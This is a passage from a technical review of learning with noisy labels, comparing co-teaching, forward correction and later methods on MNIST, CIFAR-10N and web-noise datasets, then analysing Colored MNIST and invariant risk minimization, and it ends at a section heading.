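With 45 percent noise, the networks use nearly every image at first, about 78 percent after five passes, and 55 percent from the tenth pass onwards. This schedule relies on the finding by Arpit and colleagues that networks learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions. Early in training, a wrong label therefore tends to contradict the learned pattern and have a high loss. The networks exchange their selections because a network that trains on its own choices keeps reinforcing its own mistakes, while a second network with different weights will make somewhat different ones.

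The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over the last ten of 200 passes. Under pair noise, all mislabelled images from a class get the same wrong label. The version of MentorNet used here also selects low-loss images, but it uses a single network's losses to select that network's own training images, so comparing against it gives a rough test of what the exchange adds. The forward correction uses an estimated matrix.

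| Data and noise | Ordinary training | Forward correction | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 20% symmetric | 94.1 | 98.8 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| MNIST, 50% symmetric | 66.1 | 79.6 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| MNIST, 45% pair | 56.5 | 0.2 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 76.3 | 84.6 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 48.9 | 59.8 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair | 49.5 | 6.6 | 58.1 | 72.6 |

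Co-teaching performs best under heavy noise and forward correction under light symmetric noise, on both photographs and digits. The exchange of examples between co-teaching's two networks helps most with pair noise, where a network is most likely to learn labelling errors as a pattern.

Forward correction's 0.2 percent accuracy on MNIST is far worse than guessing, so its mistakes can't be random. The estimated matrix probably made each digit's neighbour look like the true class, so the correction shifted nearly every answer by one digit. Han and colleagues also blame the estimate. At 45 percent pair noise, the right label is only ten percentage points more common than the wrong one, so a modest error in the estimate is enough to reverse their order.

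The comparison puts ordinary training at a disadvantage because it measures accuracy after the network has had time to memorize the label errors. Han and colleagues show that test accuracy under ordinary training first rises to a very high level and then declines, so stopping early would have narrowed the gap.

Co-teaching was also given the true noise rate, and its accuracy depends heavily on that number. With 45 percent pair noise on MNIST, accuracy was 66.7 percent when the assumed rate was half the true rate, 87.6 percent when the two were equal, 97.9 percent when the assumed rate was 1.25 times the true rate, and 69.5 percent when it was 1.5 times. Discarding somewhat more images than the noise rate evidently helps, perhaps because the 55 percent of images with the lowest loss still include some wrong labels. The ten points gained by changing this setting exceed co-teaching's lead over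 MentorNet. At 20 percent symmetric noise, the highest assumed rate gave 99.4 percent accuracy, which would have put co-teaching ahead of forward correction. The ranking of methods on MNIST therefore depends partly on a setting that users would have to guess.

### What the two methods require of the errors

Forward correction assumes that one matrix describes the errors on every image, so a badly written 7 is treated as no more likely to be mislabelled than a neat one. Patrini and colleagues describe this assumption as an approximation that is useful when non-experts can't tell similar classes apart, regardless of the image.

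Co-teaching has looser requirements. It needs a good estimate of the noise rate, and wrong labels must have a higher loss than correct ones. Random errors meet the second condition. But if labellers mark most 7s with a faint top bar as 1s, a network can learn this as a rule, and those wrong labels will have a low loss. Morerio and colleagues observed a similar effect with pseudo-labels.

Simulated noise on digits meets these requirements by construction. The experimenter draws the errors from a matrix, without looking at the images, and can then supply the method with the matrix or the noise rate. The early MNIST results are good evidence that the methods work when their assumptions hold, but they can't show how often that happens.

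Patrini and colleagues included one test on real errors, using Clothing1M, a million pictures of clothes with noisy labels from shopping websites. They measured the matrix from images that had both a noisy and a checked label, so they didn't have to estimate it. Ordinary training reached 68.9 percent accuracy, forward correction reached 69.8 percent, and training on only the 50,000 images with checked labels reached 75.2 percent. Forward correction's gain of less than one point suggests that most of the damage came from something the matrix doesn't describe, though other features of the dataset could also have limited the gain.

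### Human errors on CIFAR-10

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) made a more controlled test possible by having people relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has three new labels per image from 747 Mechanical Turk workers, who earned three cents per ten images, plus possible bonuses. Since the original labels are almost all correct, researchers can find errors in the new labels by comparing the two sets.

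A single worker's label was wrong about 18 percent of the time, and a majority vote of three was wrong 9 percent of the time. Wei and colleagues also built a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, and its noise rate is 40 percent. This set is a stress test rather than a typical result of asking people, although every wrong label in it came from a person. Workers often confused similar classes, such as trucks with cars or one animal with another, and they preferred some names over others, such as "horse" over "deer".

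To check whether the errors depend on the image, the researchers divided each class into five clusters of similar images, using the features of a network trained on clean labels. If only the class mattered, all five clusters would have nearly the same mix of labels. They compared the human labels with simulated ones drawn from the same average matrix, and rejected the hypothesis of no difference with a p-value of about $10^{-36}$. Part of their sample came from repeating the clustering ten times on the same labels, so the p-value is too small to take literally. Still, their plots show clear differences between clusters for the human labels and none for the simulated ones.

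Wei and colleagues then trained the same methods on both kinds of labels. The comparison is close because the images, noise rate and average matrix are the same. The table gives accuracy in percent for the worst set, with the simulated column calculated from the reported gaps. Co-teaching+ is a later variant of co-teaching. CAL was designed for errors that depend on the image, and DivideMix reuses images with suspect labels as unlabelled data.

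| Method | Human errors | Simulated errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.7 | 86.7 | 9.0 |
| Forward correction | 79.8 | 86.9 | 7.1 |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.3 | 85.9 | 2.6 |
| CAL | 85.4 | 85.8 | 0.4 |
| DivideMix | 92.6 | 92.9 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training and forward correction both did clearly worse with human errors than with simulated ones. The networks also memorized wrong human labels more readily than wrong simulated ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to people making their mistakes on ambiguous or misleading images, which easily mislead a network too.

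The gap is less consistent elsewhere. On CIFAR-100N, a similar relabelling with 100 classes and 40 percent noise, ordinary training scored only 1.2 points lower with human errors than with simulated ones. Five of the eleven methods did slightly better with the human labels.

### Wrong images from web searches

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, studied errors from image searches and came to a nearly opposite conclusion. They searched the web for the name of each class in Mini-ImageNet (100 classes of everyday objects and animals) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). Three to five people then checked each image against its label. This took about 800,000 judgements and yielded some 67,000 wrongly labelled images.

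For 20 percent noise, for example, they replaced 20 percent of the original images in each class with wrongly labelled web images. For comparison, they added symmetric noise to the original datasets at the same rates, from 0 to 80 percent. The table gives the best accuracy from each run, in percent, averaged over the ten noise rates. Their own method, MentorMix, favours low-loss images and blends pairs of images and labels.

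| Data and starting point | Ordinary, symmetric | Ordinary, web | MentorMix, symmetric | MentorMix, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, random weights | 58.3 | 64.9 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Stanford Cars, random weights | 53.8 | 77.7 | 67.7 | 83.6 |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 82.3 | 81.6 | 84.2 | 83.3 |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 70.0 | 82.4 | 78.2 | 86.9 |

Web errors reduced accuracy less than symmetric ones in three of the four settings, with a difference of 24 points on Stanford Cars with random starting weights. They were also harder to correct. On Mini-ImageNet with random weights, MentorMix raised accuracy by 12.6 points under symmetric noise but only 2.1 under web noise, so the network trained with web noise ended up less accurate than the one trained with symmetric noise.

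During training with symmetric noise, accuracy peaked and then fell as the network memorized the errors. With web noise, it fell much less, and on Stanford Cars it hardly fell at all. Jiang and colleagues infer that networks may not learn the regular patterns first when the errors come from the web. Early stopping and low-loss selection both depend on networks learning those patterns first, so they may be less effective against web noise.

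### Why the two studies disagree

"Real noise" means different things in the two studies. In CIFAR-10N, every mislabelled image belongs to one of the ten classes. If workers label certain trucks as cars, a network that learns this will misclassify similar trucks in the test set. In Jiang and colleagues' study, many of the web images belong to none of the dataset's classes, such as the flies and other bugs that a search for "ladybug" returned. A network that learns to call flies ladybugs loses little accuracy on a test set without flies. This fits the milder harm that Rolnick and colleagues saw from randomly labelled images from outside the dataset's classes.

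Jiang and colleagues offer another explanation, that web errors do less harm because the wrong images resemble the right ones. This may be partly right, since a network could still learn something about insects from a picture of a fly. But resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because human errors on CIFAR-10 also involve images that resemble the wrong class, and they do more harm than simulated errors. Testing web noise restricted to images from the listed classes would help to separate the two explanations.

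The two studies also simulated noise differently. Wei and colleagues matched theirs to the human confusion matrix, so the gap they found between simulated and human noise isolates the effect of errors that depend on the image. Jiang and colleagues used symmetric noise, so their comparison changes both the images and the pattern of confusion. This makes the CIFAR-10N result the better test of the assumption behind forward correction. The web result addresses the more practical question of how much accuracy is lost by training on a cheaply collected dataset, and the loss is smaller than symmetric noise would suggest.

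### Detecting unfamiliar images

The effect of real noise also depends on what one measures. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained classifiers on noisy labels and tested whether 20 out-of-distribution detectors could flag images of a kind absent from the training data. These detectors use a trained classifier's outputs or internal features to score how unfamiliar an image is. The training sets were CIFAR-10N, CIFAR-100N and part of Clothing1M. Each was used with its real label errors, with simulated errors that had the same class-to-class error rates, and with uniform errors at the same overall rate. The unfamiliar images included MNIST digits and street numbers from SVHN.

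AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50 percent. With only 9 percent of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than 5 points. Most detectors performed better with real errors than with simulated ones at the same rate, and uniform errors were the hardest overall.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues explain this through the classifier's confidence. Uniform errors can affect any image, so the network can't learn which images warrant less confidence and becomes less confident about all of them. This makes familiar images harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones. Human errors cluster on certain classes and images, and the network can stay confident about the rest. The clustering that lowered accuracy in Wei and colleagues' experiments can therefore help a detector. In the 2024 experiments,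 which used several network designs and included early-stopped networks, none of the three kinds of noise was reliably better or worse for accuracy.

Whether detectors do better with real noise than with uniform noise depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, at a noise rate of about 17 percent, 17 of the 20 detectors achieved a better best result with human errors than with uniform ones. On Clothing1M, only five did better with real errors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend uniform noise as a test of a detector's worst case, but the Clothing1M results show that real errors can be worse.

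### Whether the order found on digits holds

On MNIST, co-teaching beat forward correction under heavy noise but lost to it under 20 percent symmetric noise. Only the heavy-noise result holds with human labels on CIFAR-10. Co-teaching+ beats forward correction by 3.5 points on the worst label set, but it also wins by 89.7 to 86.9 percent accuracy on a single-worker set where 17 percent of the labels are wrong. Ordinary training comes last on both sets.

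The change from digits to photographs doesn't explain the reversal, because forward correction was also ahead on CIFAR-10 when Han and colleagues used 20 percent symmetric noise. The improved variant of co-teaching may account for some of it. But when Wei and colleagues used that same variant and changed only the kind of error, from human to simulated with the single-worker matrix, the order changed, with forward correction reaching 91.7 percent, ordinary training 91.0 and Co-teaching+ 90.6.

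Simulated noise also hid differences between methods. On the worst set, ordinary training and six of the correction methods differed by at most 1.2 points under simulated errors, but by up to 7.7 points under human ones. CAL was the best of the seven on human labels and the worst on simulated ones, so a researcher who tested only on simulated labels would have had little reason to prefer it.

Neither of the methods first tested on MNIST ranked near the top. DivideMix reached 95.2 percent on the same single-worker set, compared with 92.9 percent for ordinary training on clean labels, but it also uses two networks and stronger data augmentation. These rankings date from 2021 and come from a ResNet-34, so they may not hold for today's pretrained models. Pretraining itself helps substantially. On Stanford Cars with web noise, it raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 77.7 to 82.4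 percent, and MentorMix added another 4.5 points. The gain on Mini-ImageNet was larger but is less informative, because the pretrained network had already learned those classes from clean ImageNet labels.

Digits could still provide a fairer test of both methods than they did in 2018. Islam and colleagues generated MNIST labels in 2026 with errors that depend on the image, and a researcher could rerun both methods on these labels in a few hours.

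## Colored MNIST and invariant risk minimization

Colored MNIST combines label noise and distribution shift. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built it for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to test the training method of that name (IRM), which is meant to ignore misleading cues. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random and coloured the digits so that the link between colour and label reverses in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 87 percent of its training images correctly but only 17 percent of the test images, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two classes.

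Arjovsky and colleagues motivate invariant risk minimization with a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the landscape, because most cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most camels in deserts. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80 percent of the cows stand on grass in one and 90 percent in the other. The link between grass and cows differs between the countries, but the shape of a cow does not. Pooling and shuffling the photographs removes the record of which country each came from, so this difference can no longer be seen. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that MNIST's creators did the same when they mixed their two groups of writers, and they argue for keeping the sources apart as separate training environments.

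### How the digits get their labels and colours

The dataset has two training environments and one test environment. Each image goes through four steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which counts as correct in both training and testing.
3. Copy the final label into a colour bit, then flip the bit with probability $p^e$. This probability is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
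4. Colour the digit red if the bit is 1 and green if it is 0.

The colour depends on the final label and not directly on the digit. If step 2 changes the label of a 3 from 0 to 1, that 3 will usually be red in training. Colour therefore helps predict which labels the noise has changed, which shape alone cannot do because the flips are random.

The test labels contain the same noise as the training labels. A classifier that reads every digit correctly and ignores colour therefore scores only 75 percent.

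*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) and *GRIT* (2025) put 25,000 Colored MNIST images in each training environment, while *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) puts 30,000 in each. All three test on 10,000 images.

### Why the experiment needs label noise

Shape agrees with the final label 75 percent of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with it 80 percent of the time in the first training environment and 90 percent in the second, an average of 85 percent. In the test environment, colour agrees with the label only 10 percent of the time.

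To combine the two cues, it helps to convert these percentages into log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a cue is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. In the pooled training data they are

$$\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10 \ \text{ for shape} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73 \ \text{ for colour}$$

Shape and colour are independent among images with the same final label, and the two labels are about equally common, so the log-odds from shape and colour add. For a red 3, colour contributes +1.73 towards label 1 and shape contributes −1.10. The total of +0.64 means a 65 percent chance that the label is 1. The table gives this chance as a percentage for each kind of image, with 3 standing for any digit from 0 to 4 and 7 for any digit from 5 to 9.

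| Image | Share of training images | Share of test images | Chance of label 1, training | Chance of label 1, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 7 | 34 | 15 | 94 | 25 |
| Red 3 | 16 | 35 | 65 | 4 |
| Green 7 | 16 | 35 | 35 | 96 |
| Green 3 | 34 | 15 | 6 | 75 |

In training, red images are more likely to have label 1, whatever the digit. The most accurate classifier on the pooled data therefore always predicts the label from colour, and it scores 85 percent. The digit's shape affects only how confident the classifier should be in its prediction. Predicting from colour in the same way scores 10 percent in the test environment.

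This is a concept shift, since a red 3 has a 65 percent chance of label 1 in training and 4 percent in testing. The mix of images also changes, with shape and colour indicating different labels on about a third of the training images and 70 percent of the test images.

Colour is a stronger cue than shape in this experiment only if the label noise exceeds 15 percent. At a noise rate of $\eta$, the log-odds for shape are $\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$, which equal colour's 1.73 when $\eta$ is 15 percent. At 10 percent noise they are 2.20, so the most accurate classifier would use shape to predict the label. With no noise, shape would predict every label and colour would add nothing.

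Relying on colour would be a poor solution to the training task if the labels had no noise, but with 25 percent noise it is the right one, and ERM is working as defined when it finds it. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, note that ERM would rely on colour here even with infinite data. Collecting more images from the same two environments and pooling them would therefore not help.

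### The IRM objective

IRM uses the difference between the two training environments, which ERM discards by pooling them. It treats a model as two parts, a representation $\Phi$ that turns an image into features and a classifier $w$ that turns the features into a prediction. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

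Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires a representation for which one classifier is the best possible in every training environment. Among the representations that meet this condition, IRM picks the one with the lowest total loss. For the usual loss, the condition means that the same features must imply the same label probabilities in every environment.

One can check each candidate representation on Colored MNIST by hand. The table shows the log-odds that the best classifier would assign in each environment.

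| Features kept | Environment with $p^e = 0.2$ | Environment with $p^e = 0.1$ | One classifier best in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1.39 | 2.20 | No |
| Shape only | 1.10 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Both, on images where they agree | 2.48 | 3.30 | No |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Red is stronger evidence for label 1 in the second environment than in the first, so no single classifier based on colour is best in both. The difference between 80 and 90 percent is enough to show that colour is unstable, even though red is evidence for label 1 in both environments and the training data contain no sign that this will reverse. Keeping no features also satisfies the condition, but the loss term rules this out because the classifier could then only guess.

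IRM needs this variation between environments. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) instead trains on a version with a single colour-flip rate of 0.1, where colour can't be distinguished from a stable cue that is right 90 percent of the time. A method trained on this version has to learn from another source that colour is unstable.

### The IRMv1 penalty

The exact objective is hard to solve, because testing any representation means first finding the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation, IRMv1, which replaces the condition with a penalty. In this version, $\Phi$ is the whole network, which outputs a single score, and $w$ is a number fixed at 1:

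$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient is the rate at which the loss in environment $e$ changes when all the network's scores are multiplied by a number slightly above 1. Smaller scores would reduce the loss if the network is too confident for that environment, and larger scores would reduce it if the network is not confident enough. Either way, the gradient is nonzero and its square adds to the penalty. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss.

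Take a classifier that gives red images the score $+a$ and green ones $-a$, in an environment where colour matches the label with probability $q_e$. The gradient works out as

$$a\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}} - q_e\right)$$

On the pooled data, the best score is $a = 1.73$, which corresponds to 85 percent confidence. The gradient is then $1.73 \times (0.85 - 0.80) \approx +0.087$ in the first environment and $1.73 \times (0.85 - 0.90) \approx -0.087$ in the second. These cancel when ERM adds them, so rescaling the scores would not reduce the pooled loss. The penalty sums their squares, which gives about 0.015. For a classifier that uses only shape, with $a = 1.10$, the gradient is zero in both environments.

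The colour classifier's penalty is small compared with its advantage in ordinary loss. Summed over the two environments, the loss is about 0.85 for the colour classifier and 1.12 for the shape classifier. The shape classifier has the lower total of loss and weighted penalty only if $\lambda$ is above about 19, so IRMv1 with a smaller $\lambda$ would still favour colour.

Arjovsky and his co-authors penalize the squared gradient, which varies smoothly. In a simple linear example, they show that an alternative penalty, the distance between the environments' best classifiers, jumps abruptly at the invariant solution, which makes that solution hard to find by gradual adjustment. To estimate the squared gradient from small batches, they multiply the gradients from two separate batches, because squaring a single noisy gradient would overestimate the penalty on average.

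*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version of the code, reports that the original program first trains without the penalty and then switches it to a high value. It describes this initial ERM phase as important for stable training.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM finds predictors that remain invariant in new environments, but only for linear models and with enough environments that differ sufficiently. For $d$ input features and a representation of rank $r$, they require more than $d - r + d/r$ environments, which means more than seven for ten features and a rank of five. The theorem does not cover their Colored MNIST experiment, which uses a non-linear network and only two environments. Creager and colleagues cite a later result that, on some non-linear data, the IRMv1 penalty has several optima, not all of them invariant.

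### Results for ERM and IRM

Arjovsky and his co-authors trained small fully connected networks ten times with each method. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with standard deviations across runs. The grey-image network uses ERM on digits without colour. The last three rows are theoretical values, and the one for colour follows from how the dataset was built.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
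|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best classifier by shape | 75 | 75 |
| Best classifier by colour | 85 | 10 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

Creager and colleagues reran the experiment and got similar results, with 86.3 and 13.8 percent for ERM and 71.1 and 65.5 percent for IRM.

The grey-image network shows that colour causes ERM's failure. It trains on the same digits and labels with the same method, and removing colour raises test accuracy from 17.1 to 73.0 percent. Its accuracy is two points short of 75 percent because it misreads about 4 percent of the digits.

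IRM closes 89 percent of the gap in test accuracy between ERM and the grey-image network. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the grey-image network outperforms IRM only slightly, but this understates a gap of six points. IRM's accuracy also varies much more between runs. It is 3.9 points higher in training than in testing, so IRM probably still makes some use of colour. A 3.9-point difference would arise if colour determined its prediction on about 5 percent of the images where colour and digit shape conflict.

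Arjovsky and his colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's score. For an invariant model, the curves for the three environments should coincide. IRM's curves were much closer together than ERM's but separated at extreme scores, which the researchers attribute to the small number of images there.

ERM's training accuracy of 87.4 percent exceeds the 85 percent that any rule based on shape and colour can reach. With about 50,000 training images, the standard error is less than 0.2 points, so chance does not explain the difference. The network must have fitted the wrong labels of some individual images.

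The network's test score suggests that it memorized more training labels than the 2.4-point excess implies. A rule based only on colour would score 10 percent on the test images. The network scored 17.1 percent, which it would reach by following shape on about 11 percent of the images where shape and colour conflict. It would then score about 83.9 percent on fresh images from the training distribution, and the remaining 3.5 points of training accuracy would come from memorized labels.

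In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) trained convolutional networks on Colored MNIST with 25 percent label noise for 20,000 steps, four times their usual number. ERM memorized the noisy labels, while IRM largely did not. They attribute the difference to the IRMv1 penalty, which reverses the direction of training on an example once the network becomes too confident about it.

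So IRM may well succeed partly by resisting noise rather than by detecting that colour is unstable. Resistance to noise can't be the whole explanation, because a network that memorized nothing and minimized the pooled loss would still classify by colour and score 10 percent on the test images.

### How far the result extends

The Colored MNIST experiment gives solid evidence, by counterexample, that ordinary training can produce a model that relies on an unstable cue more than a stable one, even when every image contains the stable cue. It also gives solid evidence that a method can avoid most of the resulting loss of accuracy on this dataset, even if no one specifies which cue is unstable.

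The Colored MNIST results don't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose on other data. A rule that predicts from colour alone has a test accuracy of $1 - p^e$, so the experimenters set the size of the failure when they chose $p^e = 0.9$. ERM fails less severely on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the bird's habitat. Creager and colleagues report that it classified 97.3 percent of test images correctly on average and 60.3 percent in the worst group, waterbirds on land. That is a serious weakness, but ERM still did far better than guessing on the test set as a whole.

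Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a method which matches the distribution of features within each class could in principle do as well as IRM, because the digits and the labels occur in the same proportions in every environment. Domain-adversarial training, which matches features without regard to class, is less promising. In each training environment, half of the images are red, so a feature that records only colour already has the same distribution in both, and the method would not penalise it.

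IRM's large lead over ERM has not carried over to photographs either. Qiao and Low compared the two on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender. They gave both methods the environment labels and used networks pretrained on ImageNet. Without added label noise, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7 percent for ERM and 87.0 percent for IRM, and on CelebA it was 88.1 percent for ERM and 88.0 percent for IRM. When they regrouped the images into two environments, as in Colored MNIST, ERM led on Waterbirds by 81.5 to 78.5 percent and IRM led on CelebA by 75.4 to 71.7 percent. IRM's result on CelebA varied by more than four points between trials.

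They suggest several reasons for the difference. Colour is much easier to learn than shape in Colored MNIST, whereas gender may be harder to recognize in a portrait than blond hair. Pretrained networks also need fewer training steps, which leaves less time for memorization. The misleading correlation also differs in strength by 10 percentage points between Colored MNIST's two training environments, but by less than 2 points in the regrouped photographs.

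The last reason fits the penalty calculation. The gradient in each environment is proportional to the gap between the environments, so the penalty is proportional to the square of that gap. Reducing the gap from 10 points to 2 makes the penalty for relying on the unstable cue 25 times smaller. Creager and colleagues show that the violation of invariance is largest at the opposite extreme, when one environment contains all the images whose colour matches the label and the other contains the rest.

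Even on coloured digits, IRMv1 fails at some other noise rates, and the scores change with the hyperparameters. Discarding an unstable cue also isn't always the right aim. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) includes a variant in which colour directly affects the label, so a classifier that ignores colour loses useful information.

### When ordinary training should succeed

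Arjovsky and colleagues do not claim that ERM generally fails. They end their paper with a dialogue between two invented students, who work through three conditions under which ERM is likely to work well.

First, the training and test data should come from the same distribution, or at least have the same $p(y \mid x)$. The students expect this to hold for many tasks where people label pictures, because the annotators see the same pixels as the model and apply much the same rule everywhere. The students expect more trouble when the label comes from a source other than the image, such as when an X-ray is labeled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient.

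*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) supports this first condition with further versions of Colored MNIST. In one, selecting certain combinations of digit and colour makes colour correlate with the label but leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged. The paper finds no clear winner between ERM and IRM under that kind of shift. When colour is an effect of the label, as in the original dataset, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM remains biased no matter how much data it is trained on.

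The second condition concerns the amount of data relative to the size of the model. A large network can fit a small training set in many ways, and training tends to select a simple one. Misleading cues are often simpler than the real pattern. For example, a green background is simpler than the shape of a cow. One of the students concludes that too little data can make a network more likely to rely on such cues.

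The third condition, known as the realizable case, is that some model in the class under consideration makes no errors in any environment. Aiming for zero training error then makes sense because the ideal invariant model also achieves it. An unstable cue is wrong on some training images, so a classifier that relies on it alone cannot reach zero error. The students add that ERM would need data from many environments to become invariant in this way. A large network could still use the unstable cue for most images and memorize the exceptions, so the third condition does not remove the need for the second.

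Without label noise, Colored MNIST is realizable, because shape determines every label. Arjovsky and his co-authors flipped a quarter of the labels, which moved the task outside the conditions under which they expect ERM to work. Their result is therefore less relevant to naming the object in a clear photograph than to problems like predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray, where the image may not contain enough information to determine the label.

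## What changes when the label-noise rate in Colored MNIST changes

Arjovsky and colleagues reported IRM's success on Colored MNIST at one label-noise rate, 25 percent. With less noise, the practical version of IRM can use colour, and in some settings it does worse than ordinary training. With more noise, once ordinary networks memorize the wrong labels, those that score best in-distribution can score worst out of distribution.

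### A model with two bits

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) reduces each coloured digit to two bits, which makes it possible to study IRM without training a network. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape bit $X_1$ differs from the label with probability $\alpha$, the label-noise rate. The colour bit $X_2$ differs from the label with probability $\beta_e$, which varies between environments. This model represents Colored MNIST for a network that recognises every digit correctly.

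Most of the analysis uses the squared loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$. The best prediction under this loss is the average label, so a prediction of 0.8 means a 90 percent chance of +1.

Kamath and colleagues also separate two versions of IRM that earlier work had often treated as one. Exact IRM allows any function on top of the representation, while linear IRM allows only a linear function. IRMv1 approaches linear IRM as the penalty weight $\lambda$ grows. They prove that every predictor that passes the exact test also passes the linear one, but that some predictors pass the linear test and fail the exact one.

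The table gives predictions for images whose shape bit is +1. Reversing both bits changes only the sign of the prediction. With 25 percent label noise, the colour bit is wrong 10 percent of the time in one training environment and 20 percent in the other. With 10 percent label noise, these rates are 20 and 25 percent. In the reversed test environment, the colour bit is wrong 90 percent of the time.

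| Label noise | Method | Prediction, colour +1 | Prediction, colour −1 | Loss on the reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | ERM | 0.889 | −0.308 | 0.985 |
| 25% | Linear and exact IRM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 10% | ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.28 |
| 10% | Linear IRM | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.38 |
| 10% | Exact IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 |

At 25 percent noise, both versions of IRM find the predictor that ignores colour. ERM's predictor relies on colour, and its loss is nearly twice the 0.5 from always predicting zero.

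At 10 percent noise, exact IRM still ignores colour, but linear IRM depends on it more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. (The paper gives ERM's loss as 0.28. The predictor in the table works out at 0.30, which leaves the order unchanged.)

Accuracy alone would not reveal this failure. At 10 percent noise, all three methods predict the class that the shape bit indicates, so all three are right 90 percent of the time in every environment. They differ only in confidence. In the reversed test, when shape and colour both indicate +1, the label is +1 only half the time, but linear IRM gives +1 a probability of 98 percent. When shape indicates +1 and colour indicates −1, the label is +1 about 99 percent of the time, but linear IRM gives +1 a probability of only 65 percent. These errors matter to anyone who uses the probabilities, for example to decide which cases a person should review.

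### Why the linear test lets colour through

Exact IRM requires the average label at each value of the prediction to be the same in every environment. Linear IRM requires only that multiplying all the predictions by one common factor would not reduce the loss in any environment. For squared loss, this means

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-Y)\,f(X)\big] = 0 \quad \text{in every environment}$$

The expectation runs over all images, so an error on one kind of image can cancel an error on another. The errors of linear IRM's predictor cancel this way at 10 percent noise. When shape and colour agree on +1, it predicts 0.956, but the average label is 0.946 in the first training environment and 0.929 in the second, so the prediction is too high. When shape indicates +1 and colour indicates −1, it predicts 0.294, but the average labels are 0.385 and 0.5, so the prediction is too low. Scaling the predictions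 down would correct the first error and worsen the second by the same amount. Exact IRM rules out this representation because the best prediction for each kind of image differs between the environments.

Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, gave Kamath and colleagues a short derivation of when such predictors exist. Write the predictor as $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with $a = 1-2\alpha$ for the strength of the shape cue and $b_e = 1-2\beta_e$ for the strength of the colour cue. The linear condition becomes

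$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1a + w_2b_e$$

Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for another leaves $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. If $w_2 = 0$, the predictor ignores colour, and $w_1$ is either $a$ (the shape predictor) or zero. Otherwise

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a} \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

The square root is real only if $a^2 > \tfrac{1}{2}$, which requires a noise rate below 14.6 percent or above 85.4 percent. At 25 percent noise, the predictors that use colour therefore do not exist, which leaves linear IRM only the shape predictor or the zero predictor. The original experiment happened to use a noise rate at which the approximation works.

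The two extra solutions do not contain $b_e$, so they pass the linear test in every environment, whatever the strength of the colour cue. Adding training environments therefore cannot eliminate them. At 10 percent noise, linear IRM selects the same predictor regardless of the number of environments, as long as colour is wrong less than 28 percent of the time in each. Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ does not help either, because it moves IRMv1's solution smoothly from ERM's to linear IRM's and raises the weight on colour from about 0.25 to 0.33.

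The limit depends on the loss. With the logistic loss, which is more common for classifiers, Kamath and colleagues found the same failure at 5 percent label noise with Colored MNIST's original colour settings. With this loss and these settings, the extra predictors exist only when the noise rate is below about 7.7 percent.

### Changing only the noise rate

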